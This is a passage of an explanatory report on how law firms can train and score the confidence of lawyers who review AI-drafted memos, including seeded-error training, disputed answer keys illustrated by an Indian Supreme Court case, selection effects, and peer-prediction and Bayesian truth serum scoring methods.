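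The main advantage of training is that it can change how reviewers check. An overconfident lawyer may stop reading a memo after ten minutes and report 95% confidence that it is correct. The firm can later lower that figure to 90%, but it won't catch an error that way, even one the lawyer would have found with another half hour of reading. Training may persuade the lawyer to keep reading, although none of these experiments tested that.

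### A programme for legal reviewers

None of these trials trained practising specialists on AI outputs, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Kelly and Mandel trained specialists, but on general knowledge, while Li and Steyvers worked with members of the public. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had all taken a course on using AI, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

A training programme for lawyers would need memos with known answers. A firm could have several specialists check a set of memos thoroughly and then plant, or "seed," errors in some of them, such as a reversed holding or a repealed version of a statute. The trainer would then know exactly which errors each reviewer missed. The set would also need plenty of sound memos, so that reviewers who doubt everything find out that they are underconfident.

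Before learning the answer, reviewers would state the probability that each memo's conclusion is right. The firm would then show them their calibration plots and explain the errors they missed, since Stone and Opel's results suggest that neither kind of feedback can replace the other. The memos should cover unrelated legal questions. Kadane and Lichtenstein argue that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. It would be if reviewers learned to distrust reasonable probability estimates because twenty memos on one statute all turned out wrong.

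The time required is a serious obstacle. One of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions had 200 questions, and reviewing 200 memos at an hour each would take five working weeks. Trainers could use single paragraphs or individual citations instead, but calibration carries over poorly between tasks, so practice on short items might not help with whole memos. Training sets also need a higher error rate than real work has, or reviewers would see too few errors to learn from. Trainers should tell reviewers the error rate in both settings so that they don't become too suspicious in their ordinary work.

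The most serious objection to seeding is that reviewers may learn to catch only the kinds of error that were planted. Suppose 20 of every 100 memos are wrong: 10 misquote an authority and 10 omit an important case. An untrained reviewer catches 30% of each kind and never objects to a sound memo, so 85% of the memos that pass are right. The firm then trains the reviewer with planted misquotations only, until the reviewer catches 90% of misquotations.

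In a practice set with 20 misquotations per 100 memos, 98% of the memos the reviewer passes are now right, and the reviewer learns to give them 98% confidence. In real work, the reviewer still misses most of the omitted cases, and only 91% of the memos they pass are right. The training has made the reviewer better at finding errors but overconfident by seven percentage points.

Firms can reduce this problem by including errors that the tool has made, which specialists would have to find by fully checking randomly chosen memos. They can also leave some kinds of error out of the training and use them only in the final test. If reviewers catch many more of the errors they practised on but no more of the others, the training was too narrow.

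A proper trial would randomly assign lawyers to receive calibration feedback, instruction about errors, both or neither, then test them several weeks later on new memos. The group that receives neither should review as many practice memos as the other groups, to avoid the problem in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

After training, a firm could keep planting occasional errors in reviewers' ordinary work. This would give lawyers the regular feedback they usually lack and give the firm a rough estimate of what share of errors each reviewer catches. For example, a reviewer who has caught 30 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 46% to 72% for errors of that kind. The firm would also have to record every planted error and remove it before the work reached a client.

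Seeding errors works only if other lawyers would agree that they are errors. A trainer who changes "may" to "must" in a quotation from a statute knows that the memo is now wrong. But when courts are divided on a question, a trainer who reverses the memo's conclusion can't be sure whether the change introduced an error or corrected one.

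## When experts disagree about the right answer

Before a firm can score a reviewer who was 80% confident in the non-compete memo, it has to decide what to treat as the correct answer. That choice makes no difference when the error is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. But when courts disagree about clauses like the one in the memo, the choice can affect the reviewer's score more than the quality of the review does.

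### How questions get their answers

| What settles the question | Example in law | Example in medicine or accounting | Main weakness as a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking it up | Does the cited case exist? | Did the customer pay the invoice by year end? | The source may be out of date |
| A later event or ruling | Will a court enforce this clause? | Will the borrower default? | It comes late, and only for some questions |
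| An authority's decision | Does the senior partner accept the memo? | Will the regulator accept this accounting treatment? | The authority may be mistaken |
| Majority opinion | Would ordinary readers say the policy covers this loss? | What do most radiologists see in this scan? | It hides the minority |
| Nothing | Would a court have enforced a clause that nobody challenged? | What was an unsold private company worth in 2019? | There is nothing to score against |

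One memo can raise several of these questions. A paralegal can look up its citations in an afternoon, but a court may take years to rule on the clause it interprets, or may never do so.

Majority opinion is usually a stand-in for the right answer, but sometimes it is close to the answer itself. US judges often give the words of a contract their ordinary meaning, so what most readers think is part of the legal question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes from an earlier survey of 1,338 American readers. Most readers thought the policy covered the loss in 84 of the disputes and thought it didn't in the other 54. The paper compares AI models with these readers instead of with one fixed answer, and warns that a judge might decide the same dispute differently.

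Their results also show why a firm couldn't have just asked an AI model for the answer key. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "yes or no?" and "no or yes?" In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. Some of the wordings included "not," which language models have often handled badly, and the models were small or old by today's standards. Newer models may be more consistent, but a firm would need to check that before relying on them.

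Correct answers are often easier to establish in medicine than in law. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, regardless of what radiologists thought of the scan. Their rating of how suspicious the scan looked is harder to check, because a harmless lump can look suspicious. In accounting, defaults eventually show how accurate a bank's estimate of its loan losses was. Whether the estimate was reasonable is harder to judge, because a recession can make even a reasonable estimate badly wrong.

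### A Supreme Court ruling that lasted two years

Even a ruling from a country's highest court can be only a temporary standard for judging whether an answer is correct. In India, a buyer whose seller backs out of a contract can ask for "specific performance," an order requiring the seller to carry out the contract instead of paying compensation. Judges could previously choose whether to grant it. An amendment that took effect on 1 October 2018 made it the normal remedy, with some exceptions, but lawyers disagreed over whether the new rule applied to contracts signed earlier.

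The Supreme Court considered the question in a dispute over two 1997 agreements to sell land near Hyderabad. The buyer had paid most of the price and sued in 2002. The table tracks two conclusions an AI memo might have reached.

| Date | Decision | "The buyer will get the land" | "The amendment doesn't apply to earlier contracts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Trial court refuses specific performance | Wrong | No amendment yet |
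| April 2021 | High Court orders transfer of 90% of the land | Mostly right | Wrong |
| August 2022 | Supreme Court reverses the High Court | Wrong | Right |
| November 2024 | Supreme Court recalls its 2022 judgment and restores the High Court's | Mostly right | Undecided |

In 2022 the Supreme Court held without hesitation that the amendment "cannot apply" to earlier transactions, according to LiveLaw (2022), an Indian legal news service. A reviewer who checked a memo in 2023 and was 95% confident in that conclusion would have had a Brier penalty of 0.0025, which is close to perfect.

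Then the Court recalled the judgment. Bar and Bench's *2018 amendments to Specific Relief Act retrospective* reported that the Court had held the amendment retrospective. A firm that updated its answer key from that report would have changed the reviewer's penalty to 0.9025. On the same day, LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Recalls Judgment Which Held 2018 Amendment To Specific Relief Act* (2024) described a review on factual points, which is closer to what the Court had done.

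The 2022 judgment had accepted a seller's statement that the required documents were ready, although she and other witnesses later admitted under cross-examination that they weren't. In *M/s Siddamsetty Infra Projects Pvt. Ltd. Versus Katta Sujatha Reddy & Ors* (2024), Chief Justice Chandrachud wrote that the buyer deserved the land "even assuming" that judges still had discretion over earlier contracts, so he didn't need to decide whether they did.

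The Supreme Court restored the High Court's judgment without endorsing or rejecting its reasoning that the amendment applied to earlier contracts, which left lawyers without an answer. Chatterjee (2025), in *The Specific Relief Amendment*, concluded that the question was unsettled. In October 2025, the Supreme Court of India (2025) noted in a different case that the review had not specifically held that the amendment governs earlier lawsuits. Both judges in that case had also sat on the review. They applied the old law, partly because the decision under appeal was older than the amendment. LiveLaw's headline, *2018 Amendment To Specific Relief Act Is Not Retrospective, Clarifies Supreme Court* (2025), was firmer than the ruling, and a firm that relied on it would have changed the reviewer's penalty back to 0.0025.

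The reviewer's work was the same throughout, so whether 95% confidence was too high depends on what the firm had asked. Lower courts in 2023 had to follow the 2022 ruling, so 95% was reasonable if the firm had asked how a court would decide the issue then, but riskier if it had asked how the courts would decide it when the client's case ended.

Researchers who write tests have the same difficulty. John and colleagues included this question in their test of AI systems and expected a reliable system to point out that the law was uncertain. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, and the researchers counted this as an error. But they had also told the systems to give a definite verdict. They describe the question as open, yet later in the paper they mention the amendment's "prospective nature," as if it were settled that earlier contracts were unaffected.

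### The same confidence under different keys

A reviewer's score can also change with the answer key, even if the law stays the same. Suppose 60% of employment lawyers would endorse the non-compete memo's conclusion and 40% would reject it. If the firm uses the verdict of one of these lawyers, chosen at random, as the key, a reviewer who reports confidence r has an expected penalty of (r − 0.6)² + 0.24, by the formula that showed the Brier score to be proper.

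The best report is 0.6, and even that has an expected penalty of 0.24. A reviewer who reports 0.95 can expect 0.3625.

If the firm instead uses the majority view of the whole profession, the conclusion always counts as correct, so the penalty for 0.95 falls to 0.0025, while the penalty for 0.6 is 0.16. A small panel gives results in between, because a panel of three or five can easily have more dissenters than supporters by chance.

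| Who supplies the key | Chance that the conclusion counts as correct | Expected penalty for saying 60% | Expected penalty for saying 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.3625 |
| Majority of 3 | 65% | 0.2304 | 0.3193 |
| Majority of 5 | 68% | 0.2235 | 0.2882 |
| Majority of 25 | 85% | 0.1908 | 0.1409 |
| Majority of the profession | 100% | 0.1600 | 0.0025 |

The reviewer who says 95% has a better expected score than the one who says 60% only if the panel has at least 15 lawyers. A firm could therefore change which of them it promotes by hiring a larger panel.

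The answer key also affects whether a reviewer looks overconfident. If 100 memos each divide lawyers 60 to 40, a reviewer who always sides with the majority at 95% confidence is overconfident by 35 percentage points when individual lawyers supply the key. The same reviewer is underconfident by 5 points when the key is the majority view of the profession. A reviewer who sides with the majority at 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated under the first key and underconfident by 40 points under the second. Training with the second key would teach both reviewers to report 100% confidence on memos that 40% of lawyers would reject.

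Researchers disagree about how to measure an AI model's calibration when people disagree about the right answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't apply where people inherently disagree, because the usual definition of perfect calibration assumes every prediction is simply right or wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accepts much of this criticism but keeps ECE as a practical measure. It treats the correct label as a random draw from the labels people gave the item, as in the first row of the table, on the grounds that someone using the system will usually encounter one person's judgment rather than the full range of opinion.

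The majority answer can still be a suitable key. If the 40% have overlooked a recent statute, they are mistaken, and the reviewer who said 95% deserves the better score. But if they have read everything and weigh it differently, scoring against the majority hides a disagreement that the client would want to know about. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) describes telling errors apart from hard cases as an important and unfinished task.

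### How much legal experts disagree

Most published legal data can't help with that task, because the people who prepared it removed the disagreements. Researchers build these data sets by having people label legal texts, for example by marking which clauses impose a duty. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how researchers handled conflicting labels and found that every data set he analysed kept only one final version of the labels. Many of the accompanying papers said little about how the researchers had arrived at that version.

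For *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024), eight third-year law students labelled 200 provisions of EU law, with two or three students on each task. They had already practised for three months, for four to eight hours a week. After the first attempt, the researchers told the students where they disagreed, but not what the others had written, and let them make changes. One of the researchers then resolved the remaining conflicts. The team kept a record of each stage.

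The scores below measure agreement after allowing for chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| What the students marked | First attempt | After their own changes | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

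The students agreed almost completely about references, which are easy to recognise in the text, but much less about powers. For example, a provision that member states "shall establish" a legal framework could oblige them to act or give them authority to make rules. The students' first labels for powers matched 89% of the time, but this figure obscures their disagreement. Most passages contain no power, so the students could match that often just by leaving the same passages blank.

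Scores on prohibitions rose before the arbiter stepped in, which suggests that many of the initial conflicts were mistakes. The arbiter was supposed to correct only the remaining mistakes and leave genuine disagreements alone. But the final scores were so high that van Dijck and colleagues think he probably applied his own interpretation instead. A law firm that lets a senior partner settle every disputed memo would have the same problem. Its answer key would look reliable because the partner's opinion had replaced the disagreements.

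The students also contradicted their own labels when they labelled 20 of the provisions a second time, apparently without remembering them. For obligations, their second labels matched their first between 70% and 79% of the time. One student's labels for "if-then" statements matched only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, although that student had agreed well with the others on the first attempt. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students often found more than one reading justified. Fatigue may also explain the inconsistency, because the students did the second labelling at the end of 30 to 50 hours of work. The sample of 20 provisions is too small for precise figures.

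If specialists are this inconsistent about whole memos, no one could match their verdicts perfectly. Suppose a specialist who judges each memo twice gives the same yes-or-no verdict 77% of the time, and every memo is equally difficult. The specialist then reaches their usual verdict about 87% of the time. Even someone who knew the specialist's usual verdict on every memo would wrongly predict about 13% of their actual verdicts.

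More expertise doesn't necessarily bring more agreement. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two experts in international human rights law to mark the facts that mattered to the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and the two agreed only weakly. They might have agreed more often about who should win, and two people can't represent a whole field.

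Xu and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to missing legal context. Some of the EU students' disagreements had a similar cause. The students saw each provision separately, so they couldn't check whether it was an exception to a general rule. Two lawyers may likewise disagree about the non-compete memo because one assumes that the employee resigned and the other assumes that the employee was dismissed. A firm could resolve that disagreement by stating in the question how the employment ended. The disagreement isn't evidence that the law is unsettled.

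### How many others share a reading

A reviewer who knew that 60% of lawyers would endorse the memo could report 60% confidence. Usually the reviewer has to guess that share, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call false consensus bias.

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, studied whether laypeople and judges overestimate agreement with their own reading of a contract. They used insurance disputes like ones that courts had decided inconsistently. The lay readers disagreed about what the policies covered, yet overestimated how many others would share their interpretation. A much larger replication has since found the same pattern, though it was stronger for some contracts than for others.

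Some of this is sensible, because a person's own reading is some evidence of how others will read the same words, as Belitz and colleagues argued about predicting judges. But the real level of agreement can be surprisingly low. On a question that divides lawyers 60 to 40, a lawyer has a 60% chance of being on the larger side, where 60% agree with them, and a 40% chance of being on the smaller side, where 40% do:

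0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A reviewer who follows their own reading will match another randomly chosen lawyer only 52% of the time. If the reviewer assumes that 85% of lawyers agree and so reports 85% confidence on every memo, they will be overconfident by 33 points, even if their legal reasoning is as good as anyone's.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani gave nearly 1,000 law students statutes to interpret. The students' answers about whether a statute was ambiguous in their own view depended strongly on which policy they preferred, but their answers about whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning didn't show that bias. The two studies are compatible. Thinking about other readers may stop people from calling a statute clear because they like the result, but still leave them too optimistic about how many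 readers would agree with them.

### Whether there is a right answer

Surveys can measure how much lawyers disagree, but they can't show whether one side is right. Two of the best-known legal philosophers of the twentieth century answered that question differently, and their answers lead to different views of what a reviewer's confidence means.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but may not settle whether a child can ride a toy car there. Hart thought the law has no answer in the doubtful cases until a judge uses discretion to supply one.

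Ronald Dworkin criticised this view from the 1960s onwards, arguing that the law contains principles as well as rules. He cited an 1889 New York case in which a man had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The statute made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought that judges in hard cases should look for the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. He believed there was nearly always a right answer, even when good lawyers couldn't agree on it.

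Suppose a reviewer in early 2022, before the Supreme Court ruled, was 80% confident that the Indian amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts. If existing law left the question open, Hart's view implies that it had no right answer yet, so the reviewer could be right or wrong only about what the court would do. On Dworkin's view, the reviewer could already have been right about the law. The ruling would then be evidence of the answer, but the court could have got it wrong. Reviewers could therefore be well or badly calibrated on such questions, but nobody could measure this directly.

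They would also disagree about how to mark a memo that treats an open question as settled. In March 2025, a memo might have said flatly that the amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts. A follower of Hart could call the memo wrong because the law didn't yet contain an answer. A follower of Dworkin might be 70% confident that it was right. If the memo had said "the courts haven't settled this," both could have been 95% confident that it was right.

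Expert disagreement doesn't show whether a question has a right answer, since we would expect a 60–40 split either on a question with no answer or on a very difficult question that has one. A follower of Dworkin also has no reason to report 60% confidence merely because 60% of lawyers agree. A reviewer who has found a better argument than the majority's could reasonably be 95% confident in a conclusion that most lawyers reject. Scoring that reviewer against other lawyers' verdicts would measure how well the reviewer predicts colleagues' opinions.

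Hart didn't think judges are always right, either. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game, whose decision is final but can still be mistaken, because the scorer is supposed to apply the rules, not invent them. The Indian review fits this description. The 2022 judgment was final for two years, but it was wrong about what the witnesses had said, which Hart and Dworkin would both recognise as an error.

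They could also agree on how to score a forecast. "There is an 80% chance that the Supreme Court will rule this way by the end of 2022" has a clear outcome on either view. A firm that asks reviewers for such forecasts can measure their calibration without taking a position in legal philosophy, but the results show how well reviewers predict judges, not how well they understand the law.

This problem hardly arises for many medical questions. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, one of them is wrong. Accounting is sometimes closer to law. When a standard calls for a reasonable estimate, one auditor can accept $9 million and another $10 million without either being wrong.

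### Late answers and selected cases

A ruling may come too late for a reviewer to learn from it. The buyer of the land near Hyderabad sued in 2002, got a first decision eight years later and waited until 2024 for the last one. A reviewer who had said in 2002 that the buyer was 95% likely to get the land would have looked badly wrong, then right, then wrong again, and finally right. The final decision gave the buyer 90% of the land, which is hard to record in a score that allows only 1 or 0.

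Waiting for answers also distorts a reviewer's record, because easy questions tend to be settled sooner. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 memos an 80% chance of being right, and 80 of them are. Sixty concern routine questions that are settled within a year, and 54 of those memos are right. The other 40 concern contested questions that take five years, and 26 of those memos are right. After one year, the firm sees 90% accuracy and tells the reviewer to be more confident. If the reviewer then gives every memo a 90% chance, they will be overconfident by 25 points on the contested ones, where a client is most likely to need an accurate figure.

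In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties to a dispute usually settle when both sides can see who would win, so trials contain an unusually large share of close cases. In their basic model, where both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs win about half of the cases that go to trial, however strong plaintiffs' claims are in general. Real win rates often differ from 50%, partly because one side may know more or have more to lose.

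The effect on a reviewer's record can be large. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in the conclusion of each of 1,000 memos, and a court would uphold exactly 900 of them. Opponents challenge 18 of the 900 sound conclusions (2%) and 18 of the 100 unsound ones (18%), so the courts uphold half of the 36 conclusions they review. The reviewer appears overconfident by 40 percentage points in those cases, although they are perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 memos.

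Selection can also make a reviewer look too cautious. If the firm settles every case where it finds a flaw in its memo, the courts will mostly see cases where the memo was sound. To correct for either effect, the firm would need to know how likely each memo was to end up in court, and whether that depended on whether the memo was right.

Doctors and financial auditors have similar gaps in their records. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for a suspicious lump than for one that looks harmless, so they learn more about their false alarms than about the cancers they missed. They could biopsy a random sample of the harmless-looking lumps if the risk to patients were acceptable, but a law firm can't send a random sample of its memos to a judge. It can ask other lawyers to review them, but then it is checking the memos against another lawyer's opinion.

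## Ways to score confidence without an agreed answer

When a question has no agreed answer, scoring against a single answer key can penalise a good reviewer, but a firm can still score much of what the reviewer says about a memo. The proposed methods replace "Is the conclusion right?" with a question that somebody can answer. The score then measures something other than confidence in the conclusion. The difference can be small, but it is sometimes large.

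### Separating the parts a lawyer can check

The simplest method is to split the memo into smaller claims and ask for a probability for each. A reviewer of the non-compete memo might write:

| Claim | Reviewer's confidence | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | 99% | A legal database |
| The quotation from it is accurate | 97% | The text of the decision |
| The case supports the memo's point | 90% | Usually, a second lawyer's reading |
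| The clause is unenforceable | 70% | Perhaps nothing |

A memo with ten citations then gives the firm about thirty judgments to score. They provide less information than thirty judgments from different memos, because mistakes in the same memo are likely to be related.

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) tested whether lawyers agree more when they assess an answer piece by piece. Lawyers scored AI answers to 150 questions about contracts, on topics such as which law governs the agreement. In one method, they rated the whole answer on five-point scales. In the other, a language model divided the answer into pieces of information, and the lawyers tagged each piece as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and added anything missing. The correctness score was the number of correct pieces divided by the total of correct and incorrect pieces. Irrelevant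 and missing pieces counted towards a separate relevance score.

Two lawyers gave the same correctness score to 77% of the answers with the five-point scale and 88% with the split answers. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed, at 53% and 54%.

Some of the gain in agreement on correctness may come from the scale. Two lawyers who find no errors in a split answer both give it a perfect score, but on a five-point scale one might give it a 4 and the other a 5. This could happen often, because most of the answers were fully correct. The result for relevance matters more for legal memos, because that score includes omissions. Splitting a memo into claims doesn't reveal a case it left out. These lawyers could search the whole contract for missing information, but a case missing from a memo could be anywhere in the law.

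Splitting also leaves the last row of the table unscored, which is the part the client is paying for. A reviewer's good record on citations is weak evidence that the 70% estimate is well calibrated, because calibration carries over poorly between tasks.

### Asking for two numbers

The interpretive part often combines doubt about what the law is with doubt about how it applies. Suppose the memo's conclusion depends on whether the state's courts may narrow a clause that is too broad. The reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the strict reading, under which they may not, will prevail. Under that reading the reviewer is 95% confident that the clause is unenforceable, and under the other reading only 10%. The overall confidence is:

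0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61

Another reviewer could reach the same figure while being nearly certain of the law:

0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.61

A firm that sees only "61%" can't tell these reviewers apart, yet it should respond to them differently. The first has found an unsettled legal question, and the client needs a warning about it. The second doubts that this particular clause is too broad, and more facts about the client's job might resolve that doubt.

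Scoring is also easier when reviewers give separate probabilities that a reading will prevail and that the conclusion follows under that reading. Lawyers who disagree about whether courts may narrow the clause can still judge whether the memo's conclusion follows if courts may not. The firm can therefore use other lawyers' answers to score the 95% for the conclusion soon after the review, and score the 60% for the reading once a court settles the question.

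If the strict reading prevails and the clause fails, the two logarithmic scores add up neatly:

log₂(0.6) + log₂(0.95) = −0.74 − 0.07 = −0.81 = log₂(0.57)

The reviewer gets the same score as if they had given 57% to the whole combination, and the firm can see that nearly all of the loss came from uncertainty about the law. The 10% isn't scored because it applied only if the other reading won.

The first question should be about what a named court will decide, not about which reading is best, because Farnsworth and colleagues found in a survey that policy preferences swayed law students less when the question was about other readers.

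This method takes more of the reviewer's time, and someone has to list the possible readings in advance. A court might choose one that nobody listed, or none at all. In the dispute over the land near Hyderabad, the Indian Supreme Court gave the buyer the land without deciding whether the amendment applied to earlier contracts. A firm could have scored a reviewer's forecast that the buyer would win, but not the probability the reviewer gave to either reading of the amendment.

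### Forecasting a court or a panel

A firm can also score forecasts of how a particular court will rule, which avoids having to decide who is right. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known test of how well lawyers make such forecasts. It compared legal specialists' predictions with a statistical model's for every case argued before the US Supreme Court in its 2002 term. The model got 75% of the outcomes right, and the specialists got 59.1%.

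Of the 83 specialists, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice, according to a companion paper, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004). They predicted cases in their own fields and could read anything they liked. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as which court it came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Its predictions were based on patterns in those facts across 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices.

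The specialists were slightly better than the model at predicting individual justices' votes (67.9% against 66.7%). They predicted case outcomes less accurately than the model, mainly because they were poor at predicting the justices in the middle, especially Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. They did better than the model in cases about the powers and procedures of the courts, which probably depended on technical points of law. The comparison covered 68 cases from one term, so the result could differ in another year or with other specialists.

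The model's success is a reason to be careful about using court forecasts to assess reviewers. As Martin and colleagues point out, the six facts it uses are "indifferent to law." It could not detect a misquoted statute in a brief, yet it predicted outcomes better than people who could. A reviewer scored on court forecasts might likewise do better by studying the judge's record than by reading the memo.

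Judging whether a memo states the law correctly and predicting how a judge will rule can require opposite answers. A reviewer may find that a memo ignores a binding precedent, but know that the local judge usually ignores it too. The reviewer should then have low confidence in the memo's account of the law and high confidence that the judge will reach the memo's conclusion. A client deciding whether to sue probably wants the prediction, while a partner deciding whether the AI tool reads cases correctly needs the assessment of the memo's account of the law.

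The specialists predicted only "affirm" or "reverse," so the study doesn't show whether their confidence matched their accuracy. To measure that, a firm would have to ask for probabilities, and it would still face long waits for outcomes and an unrepresentative set of cases.

A firm could score reviewers' confidence against the judgments of a named panel. For example, it could appoint three employment specialists and ask reviewers for the probability that at least two will accept each memo's conclusion. The panel wouldn't need to read every memo. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper when there is only some chance of a check. If the panel reads one memo in ten, chosen at random, every expected penalty shrinks to a tenth of its size, so an honest report still has the smallest. But a small chance of a penalty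 may not be enough to motivate careful work. The firm also must not let a reviewer's report affect which memos the panel checks.

Written standards can make a panel more consistent. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts apply such standards to AI answers about the news. Agreement between two experts, adjusted for chance and with a maximum of 1, was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned. When experts disagreed deeply, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have given different labels, and that a single label hides ambiguity. A reviewer who learns to predict such a panel's labels has learned its standards, and the firm has to decide whether it wants those standards.

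### Scoring reviewers against one another

Some methods need no separate panel, because they compare each person's answer with other people's. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest is to pay people for giving the same answer, as in an online game where two players labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but should type just "lynx," because the other player probably won't know the species.

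The same problem arises if the firm scores a reviewer's confidence against the average confidence of colleagues. Suppose a reviewer finds that the legislature has repealed the statute a memo relies on, and is only 10% confident in the memo's conclusion. If the reviewer expects colleagues to miss the repeal and average 80%, the reviewer can expect the best score by reporting 80%. An honest report of 10% would score worse, even though the repeal is what the firm most needs to hear about.

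Rewarding people for matching a group's answers works better when they believe the group knows more than they do. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants earned more for accurate forecasts, some earned more for matching the forecasts of a team of proven forecasters, and some had no such incentive. Both incentives made forecasts more accurate, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. Participants may have assumed the proven forecasters would be close to the truth, so their best strategy was to look for the truth themselves. This reasoning doesn't apply to a specialist who thinks their colleagues know less than they do.

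Peer prediction rewards a person's report for how well it predicts what another person will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses this idea to evaluate AI models without an answer key, on the principle that honest and informative answers are better predictors of other answers. But in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews, participants who played a simple version repeatedly soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People who received a fixed payment were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy, though, and telling the truth took no effort. Legal research does take effort, so a flat fee might work less well there.

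### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward people for an honest answer that they expect to be unpopular. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The "Bayesian truth serum" then adds two scores:

information score = log₂(share who gave your answer ÷ average predicted share)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log₂(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

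The average is a geometric mean, so a few very low predictions lower it sharply. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 lawyers judge the non-compete memo. Forty say it is wrong, but the lawyers had predicted, on average, that 25% would. Each of the forty gets an information score of log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.68. The sixty who say the memo is right each get about −0.3, although they are the majority. A lawyer who predicted a split of 25 to 75 also loses about 0.08 for the error in that prediction.

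Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Suppose all the lawyers know that 45% of memos like this one are wrong, that 40% of lawyers object to a wrong memo, and that 10% object to a right one. By Bayes' rule, a lawyer who objects should think the memo 77% likely to be wrong and expect 33% of lawyers to object. A lawyer who accepts it should think it 35% likely to be wrong and expect 21% to object. If the memo is wrong, these predictions average about 25%, while 40% actually object. The expected information scores are:

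| Lawyer's honest view | If they say "wrong" | If they say "right" |
|---|---|---|
| The memo is wrong | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| The memo is right | −0.48 | 0.02 |

Each lawyer does better by giving their honest view. Those who object do so even though they expect to be in the minority.

The argument assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, draws the same conclusions from the same evidence and expects the others to be honest. Lehmann reports that people's starting beliefs often differ greatly in published data. Some dishonest strategies can also score at least as well as honesty if everyone adopts them.

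The group must be large too, which is a problem for most law firms. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites Witkowski and Parkes's example of a group of three in which honesty is not the best strategy. It also notes that the score has no lower limit when someone predicts that 0% or 100% of respondents will give a particular answer. Witkowski and Parkes devised a version that works with three or more people, but only for questions with two possible answers.

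Errors that experts share are a deeper problem. Suppose every lawyer relies on the same textbook, which predates a new statute, so that 95% accept a wrong memo and everyone predicts that 95% will. The information score for accepting it is log₂(1), or zero, and nothing in the answers reveals the mistake. If a few lawyers have seen the new statute, the method can reward them, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Lawyers who all read the same AI memo before answering could come to share an error in the same way.

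Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to choose an answer instead of to pay people. They pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no mostly expected to be outnumbered, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, so the method correctly picked it.

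Confidence can't always show which answer is right, even if everyone reasons perfectly. The proof uses an example in which two-thirds of people answer yes with 67% confidence and one-third answer no with 83% confidence. The same figures can arise on one question where the answer is yes and another where it is no. A firm that collects only its lawyers' verdicts and confidence may therefore have too little information to know who is right. Asking the lawyers to predict one another's verdicts gives the firm more information.

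Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The questions covered state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and 80 skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant. All had known answers, which the researchers needed to test the method. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for legal disputes but didn't test it on any.

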